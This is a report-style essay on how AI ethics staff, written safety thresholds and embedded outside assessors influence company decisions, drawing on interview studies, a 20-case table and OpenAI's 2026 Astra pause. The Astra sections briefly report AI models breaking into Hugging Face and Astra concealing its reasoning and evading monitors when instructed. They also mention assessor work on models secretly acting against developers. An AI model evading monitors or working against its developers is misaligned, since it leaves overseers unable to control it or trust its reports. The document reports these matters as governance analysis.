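The staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed said the law is the strongest argument. One said that if a single lawyer calls something a legal requirement, this "will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". Privacy and civil rights laws have led some companies to create well-funded teams. Even a law that has not yet taken effect can help. Deng and colleagues found that staff used the prospect of the EU's AI Act to argue for money and posts.

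But legal work can displace everything else. One participant had worked on making AI systems more transparent to users before the team moved to compliance. This person said the team was now doing the right thing for the business, not for the people who would use the products.

An older argument is that a problem could bring bad publicity. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019, when few had formal procedures to rely on. Some interviewees asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. One took screenshots of an algorithm's worst results and sent them to influential colleagues.

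This argument works best once a crisis has begun. Ethics staff at social media companies had more control over products during elections and periods of unrest, and one engineer turned an emergency measure into a lasting project on sensitive content. But a company that listens only in a crisis acts after some of the harm has happened. It also has little reason to fear publicity about harms that journalists are unlikely to notice.

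Other staff avoid the subject of ethics. A participant called Kate told Ali and colleagues that she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and offered to help them "make a better product" instead. This is often honest. For example, fixing a voice assistant that cannot understand people with strong accents is both fairer and good for business. Similarly, Deng and colleagues describe recent studies in which managers took more interest in explaining their AI systems once customers asked for explanations.

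The quality argument is weaker when few users benefit. An engineer wanted to promote local posts that would help people take part in civic life, but the product team doubted that such a "little sliver of content" would help it meet its main targets. Treating ethics as quality control can also encourage crude fixes. Blocking every mention of certain identities may reduce offensive answers, but it also removes those groups from the product.

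### Bringing a fix or a number

Ethics staff can win a product team's agreement more easily by doing some of the work themselves. Some build tools that engineers can add to a product with little effort. One participant in *Minimum Viable Ethics* focused on fixes that a team could still apply at the end of development, because most teams did not think about ethics until then. This person spent less time recommending slower remedies, such as collecting better data.

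A quick repair is sensible when the launch is a week away, but it can leave the cause of the problem in place. One company introduced a list of blocked terms before public demonstrations of its most important new products, and the list broke some of its other systems. Another participant thought that product teams would choose quick repairs like this nine times out of ten if no ethics staff were involved.

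Numerical measures can also help ethics staff gain influence, because companies use numbers to set goals and judge employees. One person Ali and colleagues interviewed was told early on that everything would change if the chief executive made a measure of fairness one of the company's main targets. Without such a target, the ethicist is asking a team to give up measurable results for a benefit it can't measure.

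Engineers who agree to measure fairness often want a pass mark. "Is it 80%? 85%?" they asked one of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed. The interviewee had no good answer because neither the law nor the research provided one. Suppose a hiring tool correctly recognises 90 per cent of qualified men and 84 per cent of qualified women. Whether that six-point gap is acceptable depends on why it exists and what the company could do about it, so no general threshold can settle the question. Some interviewees thought a misleading measure was worse than none.

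Companies may also demand more proof of harm than anyone can provide. One intern's team, at a company that made its money by keeping people engaged, had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving its product alone than by slowing it down. He saw no evidence that convincing while he was there. Zuckerberg made a similar demand when he kept Instagram's cosmetic surgery filters.

### Harms without a business case

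These methods are seriously weak against harms that aren't illegal, embarrassing or bad for the product. A manager who worked mainly on fairness told Ahlawat and colleagues that when a remedy would hurt the product and there is no near-term legal risk, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today."

Some ethicists therefore narrow their requests before anyone has refused them. For example, a chatbot might make a small number of lonely people dependent on it. This breaks no law, no newspaper has reported it, and the affected users spend more time with the product. An ethicist who has already annoyed the product team twice this month may report a fault in the voice software instead of raising the dependence. The team consulted an ethicist and nobody overruled them, so the outcome scale has no label for this case, and it would not appear in the company's records either.

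This restraint is defensible because a small team has limited time and goodwill, and will probably do more good by winning several modest changes than by losing one big argument. Some participants also thought that product managers should have the final say, because they have to consider cost and usefulness as well as ethics. But an ethicist who raises only the winnable issues gives managers a misleading picture of the risks. Managers cannot weigh the chatbot problem against cost and usefulness if nobody tells them about it.

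According to Ali and colleagues' summary, Metcalf, Moss and danah boyd saw this danger in their 2019 analysis of "ethics owners". They argued that faith in technical solutions, talented individuals and the market could keep ethics owners from pursuing broader questions of justice. Deng and colleagues report a similar concern in later studies, where many practitioners feared that arguments based on profit would produce superficial compliance, even though many also relied on such arguments to persuade their managers.

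### What it costs the people who object

If persuasion fails, an ethicist can take the dispute to a more senior manager. Participants in *Minimum Viable Ethics* said that sympathetic executives had helped push through fixes that product leaders did not want. But escalating a dispute draws attention to the ethicist. One person told Ali and colleagues that loudly asking a company to slow down was "a risky thing to do", because the normal process had no place for it.

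Another participant, called Dave, had started the ethics work at his company and then left it. He expected to have to become a whistleblower if a serious problem appeared around the time of a launch, and he saw nothing that would protect him. He also thought companies put too much pressure on ethics staff who were too junior to decide whether a product should go ahead.

Speaking up is riskier for some people than for others. Ayesha, a woman of colour, said that the colleagues most committed to the work often belonged to marginalised groups, partly because they had experienced discrimination themselves. She had to answer hostile comments diplomatically when she wanted to shut them down. Many participants mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as a warning. The sample is too small to show how much more often such staff suffer for speaking up, but their belief that they do could itself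 keep some of them quiet.

Much of the work has also been unpaid. Of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed, 11 did this work in addition to their official jobs. In several cases, volunteers investigated possible bias in a model due for release, sometimes at a risk to their careers, and their results led the company to set up a full-time team. This is one of the more encouraging findings in these studies, though the company had not paid for the investigations.

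Paid ethics jobs have become more common since then, but they are not secure. Several people interviewed for *Minimum Viable Ethics* lost their jobs shortly before or after their interviews. One company laid off a senior ethics employee and informally asked a volunteer to continue some of the work.

Exhaustion is a recurring complaint in newer research as well. "You get tired of bringing up fairness," said a practitioner quoted in *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), who found that every meeting ended with targets and deadlines. Others in the study spoke of "ethical fatigue" after managers repeatedly dismissed their concerns as impractical or unprofitable. Such fatigue may reduce an ethicist's influence long before they resign, because tired people raise fewer objections.

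Rakova and colleagues also held a workshop at a machine learning conference, where several groups proposed a different solution. Employees, internal committees and board members would be able to veto an AI system, and no one could overrule them. Ethicists would then have much less persuading to do, but one mistaken objector could stop a useful product. People attending a workshop on responsible AI may underrate that risk.

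### Who is missing from these accounts?

People who agree to interviews may not be typical. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those with the worst experiences may have signed the strictest agreements when they left. Successes may be just as confidential, so it is unclear whether the interviews understate or overstate ethicists' influence.

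Most of the evidence is also American. All the participants in *Minimum Viable Ethics* worked in the United States, as did 21 of the 26 in the 2019 interviews. Deng and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the American share of the wider research, but they found only nine studies with participants from Asia. They also call for research inside the leading AI laboratories, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where the pressures may differ.

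Results could differ in countries with other customs. In a 2022 study of German start-ups, ethical practices succeeded where staff treated them as a shared responsibility and drew on the country's tradition of making company decisions in groups. An American ethicist who has to persuade product managers one at a time might find it much easier to work in such a company.

### What product staff say

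Ethics staff usually portray product managers as gatekeepers who could fix a problem if they wanted to. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), Smith, Luka and colleagues interviewed 25 product managers, who saw themselves as "guardrails" upholding standards set by senior leaders. One assumed that colleagues elsewhere had already checked whether a tool was responsible. Another said that promotion depended on releasing products, so anyone who stopped a release without offering a way forward would hurt people's careers.

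If this is accurate, some ethicists are spending months persuading managers who do not believe the decision is theirs. That belief is also convenient for a product manager, because it places the blame higher up. It may still be partly true, since the same manager may have real control over a small feature and very little over the date of a major launch.

Smith and colleagues also surveyed 303 people in product roles, about half of them product managers. Forty-seven per cent had taken steps to protect data privacy, which an individual can often do alone, but only 14 per cent had carried out adversarial testing, in which staff try to make a system misbehave. People who said their leaders were committed to responsible AI were more likely to report each practice in the survey.

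In the survey, people whose company had a policy on generative AI had about 14 times the odds of reporting adversarial testing. The researchers describe this as making the practice 14 times more likely, which overstates it. If 5 in 100 people without a policy reported such testing, the same odds ratio would mean about 43 in 100 with one, or roughly nine times as many. The survey also cannot show that the policy caused the testing. Companies that already test may be more likely to write a policy, and employees who care about the subject may be more likely to notice one.

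A policy and a helpful ethics team can still achieve very little. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues observed about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions at one organisation in 2023. Its governance team offered data scientists training, templates and personal coaching, which they mostly ignored. One team filled in the forms afterwards to show clients that it had complied. Another data scientist, when the researchers asked about ethical concerns, immediately said the project had none.

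The researchers suspected that familiar news stories about race and gender had led staff to think that ethics did not apply to their own systems, so they used AI to write stories about unexpected harms that a participant's own project might cause. In one story, software that schedules lift repairs detects that hardly anyone uses the accessible lift and keeps postponing its repairs until the lift traps the disabled employee who depends on it.

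In a controlled study with 29 practitioners, those who saw stories of harm chosen for being severe and surprising spent ten times as long looking for harms as those who saw ordinary stories, and found five times as many new categories of harm. This is evidence that a better example can make reluctant staff think, but not that they would then change a product. Such stories could also distract people from less dramatic harms that are more likely to happen.

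### Does the problem disappear without a profit motive?

Commercial pressure explains much of what company ethicists describe, but probably not all of it. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people involved with AI systems that help fight human trafficking, from organisations including police forces, companies, research groups and charities that support survivors. Most were strongly morally committed to the work, but they disagreed about which concerns required action. Some concerns shaped the design of a system, while others led to smaller changes, were postponed or had no effect.

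Do-Ngoc and Carmel attribute this largely to people's professions and institutions. Some systems, for instance, search escort advertisements for signs of trafficking, but the same signs appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. A detective and a support worker may both want to protect people, but the detective may see a useful lead where the support worker sees a risk of sending the police after someone who has not asked for help. The study includes commercial organisations, so it isn't a clean test of what happens without a profit motive. It does suggest that an ethicist at a charity would still have to persuade colleagues, though perhaps lost revenue would come up less often.

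## Do written thresholds and resident assessors bind a company more than advice?

A company that sets a written threshold for slowing down may find it harder to ignore a warning than one that only listens to advisers. But the promise binds the company only if its leaders admit that they have reached the threshold and don't rewrite it first. The best test so far came in August 2026, when OpenAI held back work on its Astra model. OpenAI and Anthropic have also begun to let outside assessors work inside their companies. These assessors see far more than an ordinary advisory board, but there is no public evidence that they have stopped or delayed a launch.

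### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds for each of three kinds of AI ability: biological and chemical knowledge, cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. These abilities could lead to thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

A model reaches "High" if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended computers. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. A model reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. OpenAI then needs safeguards during development too, even if it never plans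 to release the model. In 2025 it had not yet worked out those safeguards, so it promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had.

The staff who apply these rules cannot enforce them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a chosen deputy makes the decision, which the board can reverse. The company's leaders also appoint the group's members and can decide without them.

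The group is therefore advisory, but its case is easier to make than that of most advisers. Under the framework, a safety researcher has to show that a model meets a published definition, rather than persuade the chief executive that a pause is worthwhile. A chief executive who then refuses to act may have to explain a broken promise.

### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI began restricting its research before it raised the alarm about Astra. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided case by case what else could resume.

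On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, a conclusion it had reached the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI describes the later steps in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). Much of the paused work was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results.

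| Date | What OpenAI held back | What continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Internal work with Astra that did not meet new security controls | Astra work that met them |
| 18 August | OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release; its largest planned run and many Astra tasks were still on hold | Smaller-scale training, and Astra work that met the controls |
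| 28 August | Some smaller experimental runs | The large run restarted |
| 3 September | Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities, at first open only to selected testers | General release, with a Critical rating |

It is debatable whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt, because it never stopped all work on Astra. In its defence, it did not confirm that the model was Critical until 1 September, and by then it had specified safeguards that it considered sufficient. But it had suspected the rating since early August, and it continued some training for several weeks despite that suspicion. The framework is unclear about whether suspicion is enough to require a halt. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but on 18 August it was still describing that update as future work.

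It isn't publicly known who made the decision. Under the framework it belonged to the chief executive or a deputy, but OpenAI did not name the person in its announcements or include the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. The group may have recommended this pause or a longer one. OpenAI was also reorganising its safety staff that summer, which makes it even harder to tell who was advising whom.

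The case counts as "delayed" and then "narrowed". The evidence for the delay is good, although most of it comes from the company. OpenAI admitted that the new controls had caused "great cost and delays", and a White House official told Axios that the company had told the administration it planned to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

### Did the rule cause the pause?

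The strongest evidence for the rule is that OpenAI treated Astra differently from its other models. Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI put it under the strictest controls as soon as it suspected that the model warranted a Critical rating. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, though it required this for other advanced models only in training and testing. It estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the monitored work. No adviser or review board in the earlier cases is known to have secured comparable controls on a company's most important product.

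The rule is a weaker explanation for the two-week pause, which covered more than Astra. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But its announcement that day listed the attack as one of two reasons for the changes, and in September OpenAI wrote that it had paused training after the attack to secure its systems. In the same week as the Astra announcement, an OpenAI employee told a security conference that the company had started "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

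Outside pressure was also growing. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed security incidents of their own, and members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), published by Rep. Lieu's office. The leading AI companies had signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and Fortune reported that some in the industry credited it with the pauses. Roon, a popular commentator, hoped companies would act next time "before there's any absurd loss of control events".

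Anthropic is a useful comparison because in February it had dropped its promise to pause. In mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), it said its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. By 2 September it had also announced a training pause, after its own models caused incidents. A company can evidently pause without a written rule if something has just gone badly wrong.

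Most likely, the attack caused most of the general slowdown and the rule led OpenAI to single out Astra. The two causes may also have reinforced each other. OpenAI decides whether a model is Critical by weighing all the evidence, which leaves room for judgement, and its staff might have interpreted the same results more generously in a quieter summer.

The delay was also short. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first announcement, with safeguards that the company itself had judged sufficient. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59 per cent for the previous model. Some of this improvement probably came from research that began long before August. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also acknowledges that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it reveals in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes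 evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. The framework allowed OpenAI to decide that this was acceptable without the agreement of anyone outside the company.

### Can a company just rewrite its rules?

A company can rewrite a promise it made to itself, as both OpenAI and Anthropic have done. This objection is serious because the best time for a company to weaken such a rule is before it restricts what the company does, when few people are paying attention.

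OpenAI's 2025 framework replaced a version from December 2023. The company stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and moved nuclear risks to a category with lighter requirements. It also allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if it announces the change, remains more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", according to Obsolete. He pointed out that OpenAI had dropped a promise to test versions of its models specially trained for dangerous subjects such as bioengineering.

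The revision also improved the framework in some ways. OpenAI gave AI self-improvement its own category and paid more attention to models that might misbehave inside the company. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the new version "clearly better" but still "totally inadequate", especially for risks from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions. The Hugging Face attack later made that criticism look reasonable.

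Anthropic made a more direct change in February 2026, when it removed its commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. The commitment had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of OpenAI's framework. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the world could become less safe.

This argument is partly convincing, because a pause by the most careful company might let a less careful one take the lead. But Anthropic had competitors when it made the promise, and a promise to pause is worth little if competition is enough reason to cancel it. The change counts as "later reversed". The evidence is strong, although the original promise was a company policy, and no particular ethicist is known to have brought it about.

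Publishing the rules makes them harder to abandon unnoticed. Adler spotted the missing promise by comparing two documents, which nobody can do with advice given in a meeting. Some of these documents now have legal status. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from the Preparedness Framework, exists partly to meet Californian and European requirements.

### Assessors with a desk inside the company

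Another weakness of written thresholds is that the company measures its own models. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. These assessors are only loosely embedded ethicists, since they work for other organisations and mostly check facts about safety, but the companies let them in to examine company decisions.

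The promise was a big change from earlier practice. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published (METR, 2026).

Anthropic went further than OpenAI. It announced in October that a METR team had begun work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It cannot veto their reports, but it can remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

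OpenAI announced four assessors in November. The table draws on Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and on announcements by two of the assessors: Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
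| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

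Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. In return, Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, and its unredacted report will go to the board's safety committee.

Apollo Research cannot publish what it hears in informal conversations at OpenAI unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This would apply, for example, if an engineer mentioned over lunch that OpenAI had switched off a monitor for a week. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also gives the company some control over the informal information that makes working on site valuable.

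Critics think this falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved.

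### Have the assessors changed a decision?

No launch is known to have changed because of a resident assessor, though most assessors have had only a few weeks. The best evidence so far comes from METR's work at Anthropic between August and October. METR held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before late 2025.

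METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this report, not just the narrow categories it described in October, perhaps because the work had begun earlier. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. That is a sensible reason to withhold details of how to speed up AI research, but withholding them also protects Anthropic's commercial secrets.

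METR's access still revealed something that outsiders could not have found. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic conceded in the private version of the same report that a speedup of more than 2 was plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An assessor who can say this in public makes it harder for a company to avoid its own rule by measuring in its own favor.

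Anthropic is not known to have changed a launch in response. METR published its view of the July models in November, too late to affect most decisions about them. Its earlier reviews led to smaller changes. In May METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of another risk report after its review. METR staff have spent three weeks at each company looking for weaknesses in its monitoring systems, and found new ones both times. Companies presumably want to fix such flaws, so these exercises don't show how a company would respond if an assessor asked for a costly delay.

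Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR also acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. These ties don't make its findings wrong, and it has published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic. But METR can only report what it finds, and Anthropic decides how to respond.

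## Which structural features went with real influence?

Ethicists most often got their way when their organisation had to give up little to agree. Those who could veto a plan also did well, but they are not known to have permanently stopped anything a company badly wanted. The evidence for the other features is weaker, and the known cases show no clear benefit from protecting ethicists' jobs or separating them from a product's managers.

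### Twenty cases compared

The table covers 20 cases in which it is at least roughly clear what the ethics staff or advisers wanted and what happened. Its column headings have these meanings:

- Can refuse: they could block the plan or attach conditions.
- Automatic: a rule sent the plan to them without a request.
- Early: they acted before the organisation had spent much on the plan, announced it or put it into use.
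- Separate: they did not answer to the managers of the product or treatment.
- Job safe: they would have kept their livelihood if managers took offence.
- Law: a legal duty or accreditation rule supported their advice.
- Pressure: critics, customers or lawsuits were already pushing the same way.
- Cheap: following the advice cost little or served the organisation's own interests.

"No" under "can refuse" means no such power is publicly known, and a question mark means the record is unclear. Some entries are judgement calls that another reader would make differently.

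| Case | Outcome | Evidence | Can refuse | Automatic | Early | Separate | Job safe | Law | Pressure | Cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Antonio consultations, 1984–85 | Changed or narrowed in 34 of 44 | Fairly good | No | No | Yes | ? | ? | No | No | Yes |
| Ashley: advice to go to court, 2004 | Overruled | Strong | No | No | Yes | ? | ? | Yes | No | ? |
| IBM fever cameras, 2020 | Changed | Weak to moderate | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes | No | No | ? | Yes |
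| Google Cloud credit scoring, 2020 | Changed | Moderate to good | Yes | ? | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Google's new emotion-reading services, 2020 | Changed | Weak to moderate | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes | No | No | ? | ? |
| Microsoft synthetic voices, 2021 | Delayed, then narrowed | Moderate | Yes | ? | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
| Microsoft emotion reading, 2022 | Changed | Strong on result, weaker on cause | Yes | ? | No | Yes | No | No | ? | Yes |
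| Google Imagen, 2022 | Delayed, then narrowed | Moderate | Yes | ? | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
| Google weapons pledge, 2018 | Later reversed | Strong | Yes | ? | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Nanomaterials in laboratory waste | Changed | Moderate | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | ? | No | Yes |
| Twitter cropping, 2021 | Changed | Strong on result, weaker on cause | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
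| Claude can end conversations, 2025 | Changed | Strong on result, moderate on cause | No | ? | No | ? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Google language-model paper, 2020 | Overruled | Good on events | No | No | No | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Bing Image Creator, 2022 | Overruled | Moderate to good | No | ? | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| Facebook's boost for shared posts, 2020 | Overruled | Good | No | No | No | No | No | No | Partly | No |
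| Instagram surgery filters, 2020 | Overruled | Good | No | No | No | No | No | No | ? | No |
| Axon face recognition, 2019 | Changed, then partly later reversed | Good | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Axon Taser drones, 2022 | Overruled, then delayed | Strong | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| OpenAI adult mode, 2026 | Overruled, then delayed | Moderate on advice, strong on delay | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
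| OpenAI Astra, 2026 | Delayed, then narrowed | Good on delay | No | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | No |

Going only by the first outcome of each case, the ethics side won at least a delay in 13 and lost in seven. Google's weapons pledge therefore counts as a success and Axon's drones as a failure.

### The power to refuse

Ethics staff succeeded at first in all seven cases where they could do more than advise, compared with six of the 13 where they could only advise. The best example is Google Cloud's decision to turn down credit scoring work, because the company wanted to enter that market.

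However, the San Antonio consultants changed most of the plans they discussed without any power to refuse them. Executives can also take that power back, as Google did when it deleted its promises on weapons. Some ethics staff don't want the power to refuse. *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (Wang, Datta and Dickerson, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 people at 13 companies about what had made their employers take responsible AI more seriously. One said their ethics team compromised because this kept product teams from ignoring it: "We try not to be a gate. We try to be a steering wheel."

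A rival explanation is that companies hand over only the decisions they don't mind losing. The table can't rule this out, because no company in the seven cases clearly gave up much by following the reviewers.

### Automatic and early review

An automatic trigger brings ethicists into cases even when nobody calls them. Microsoft's reporting rule gives its reviewers a steady flow of cases, and OpenAI's written threshold led it to single out Astra. But a trigger doesn't make anyone follow the advice. The San Francisco trial of automatic visits from an ethicist, for example, found no measurable difference. A company can also break its own rule, as Axon did when it announced drones for schools without consulting its board. Organisations that adopt such rules may take ethics more seriously to begin with, which would make the rules look more effective than they are.

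Early interventions succeeded only slightly more often than late ones, in five of seven cases compared with six of ten. Google's reviewers held back only new emotion-reading services, but Microsoft withdrew one that customers were already using, so a late objection can still work. Early advice may help mainly because a plan is easier to drop before anyone has built it.

### Independence and job security

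Ethicists who did not answer to a product's managers succeeded in eight of ten cases, compared with three of six for those who did. But in six of those eight successes, the ethicists also had the power to refuse. Among ethicists who could only advise, those independent of the product's managers succeeded in two of four cases and the rest in two of five, so the advantage of independence nearly disappears. The Google Cloud committee even belonged to the division that would have sold the credit-scoring product.

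Ethicists succeeded less often when they had job security (two of four cases) than when they didn't (ten of 14). Three of the four secure cases involved outside boards, which had no power to refuse and sometimes learned of plans late, so the difference doesn't show that job security makes ethicists less persuasive.

Security probably matters more for whether people object at all, and the table leaves out objections that nobody raised. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but few people could afford to take that risk.

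### Law and public pressure

The law most clearly supported the ethics committee in Ashley's case, but it had almost no effect because nobody checked for the required court order before her hysterectomy. Accreditation inspectors likewise rarely checked whether hospitals' ethics processes worked.

Companies may respond more to the threat of fines. Nearly everyone Wang and colleagues interviewed named legal compliance as a reason to do responsible-AI work. But some said the law also hindered this work, for example by restricting collection of the race or sex data they needed to measure unfairness. When a law forces a change, the company's lawyers might have secured it without an ethicist.

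Public pressure has a mixed record too. Four of the five cases with clear pressure succeeded, compared with six of the nine without it. All 16 interviewees said fear of bad press motivated their companies, but one company responded by avoiding any visible work on responsible AI in case journalists criticised the attempt. When pressure works, it is often hard to tell what the ethicist added. Twitter, for instance, had promised to rely less on automatic cropping before its ethics team published any results.

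### Low cost

All seven requests that required little sacrifice from the organization succeeded, but only one of the seven that required a large sacrifice did. That one was OpenAI's delay of Astra, which followed a serious security incident. Five of the seven low-sacrifice requests came from people who could only advise, so the pattern does not depend on the power to refuse.

Most of Wang and colleagues' interviewees said companies were far more likely to adopt easy measures, and several said they had more resources for ethics work when business was good.

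The main objection is that the cost of a request is easy to misjudge in hindsight. Emotion reading looks like a minor feature partly because Microsoft gave it up without much trouble. If Microsoft had kept it, commentators might now call it commercially important. A fairer test would have someone estimate the cost of each request before managers decided.

### Does it help to put someone in charge?

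In every case in the table, somebody was already responsible for raising the problem, so the table can't show whether assigning that responsibility helps. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, studied a similar question about diversity programmes. They asked 708 private American workplaces which of seven programmes they had adopted and when, then matched the answers to the workforce reports these employers filed with the federal government between 1971 and 2002. They compared each workplace with itself over time, accounting for national trends, workplace size and the local labour market.

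The table shows how the odds that a manager belonged to each group changed after a workplace adopted a programme.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | No clear change | +4% |
| Diversity training for managers | No clear change | −7% | No clear change |
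| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | No clear change | −8% |
| Networking groups | +8% | No clear change | −9% |
| Mentoring | No clear change | +24% | No clear change |

The first three programmes make a person or group responsible for progress, and each helped at least two of the three demographic groups. None of the other four programmes helped more than one. The gains were modest in absolute terms. A diversity committee, for example, was associated with a rise in black women's share of managers from about 1.4 to 1.8 per cent.

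The study also suggests that legal duties work better when someone enforces them. Federal contractors had to follow affirmative action rules, but winning a contract did not by itself lead to more diverse management. After officials reviewed a contractor's compliance, the odds of being a manager rose by about 8 per cent for both white women and black men. Discrimination lawsuits preceded gains for all three groups in the study.

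This is better evidence than a collection of famous cases, because Kalev and colleagues included workplaces where nothing notable happened. They also repeated the analysis using only workplaces that eventually adopted each programme, and got similar results. But they did not assign the programmes at random. A new chief executive who wanted to promote more women might have appointed diversity staff in the same year, and the promotions might have happened without the staff.

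The results may not fully transfer to ethicists either, because a diversity officer can point to a number that anyone can check and seldom has to ask the company to give up a product. After its only ethicist left, OpenAI argued that ethics does not belong to one person. The study still gives some reason to doubt that argument. Kalev and colleagues warn that a goal which is "everyone's responsibility but no one's primary responsibility" tends to lose out to production and financial targets.

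### What the new AI laws give staff

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have turned some of AI companies' safety promises into legal duties. The laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company must follow its own published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
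| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine for breaking the framework | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

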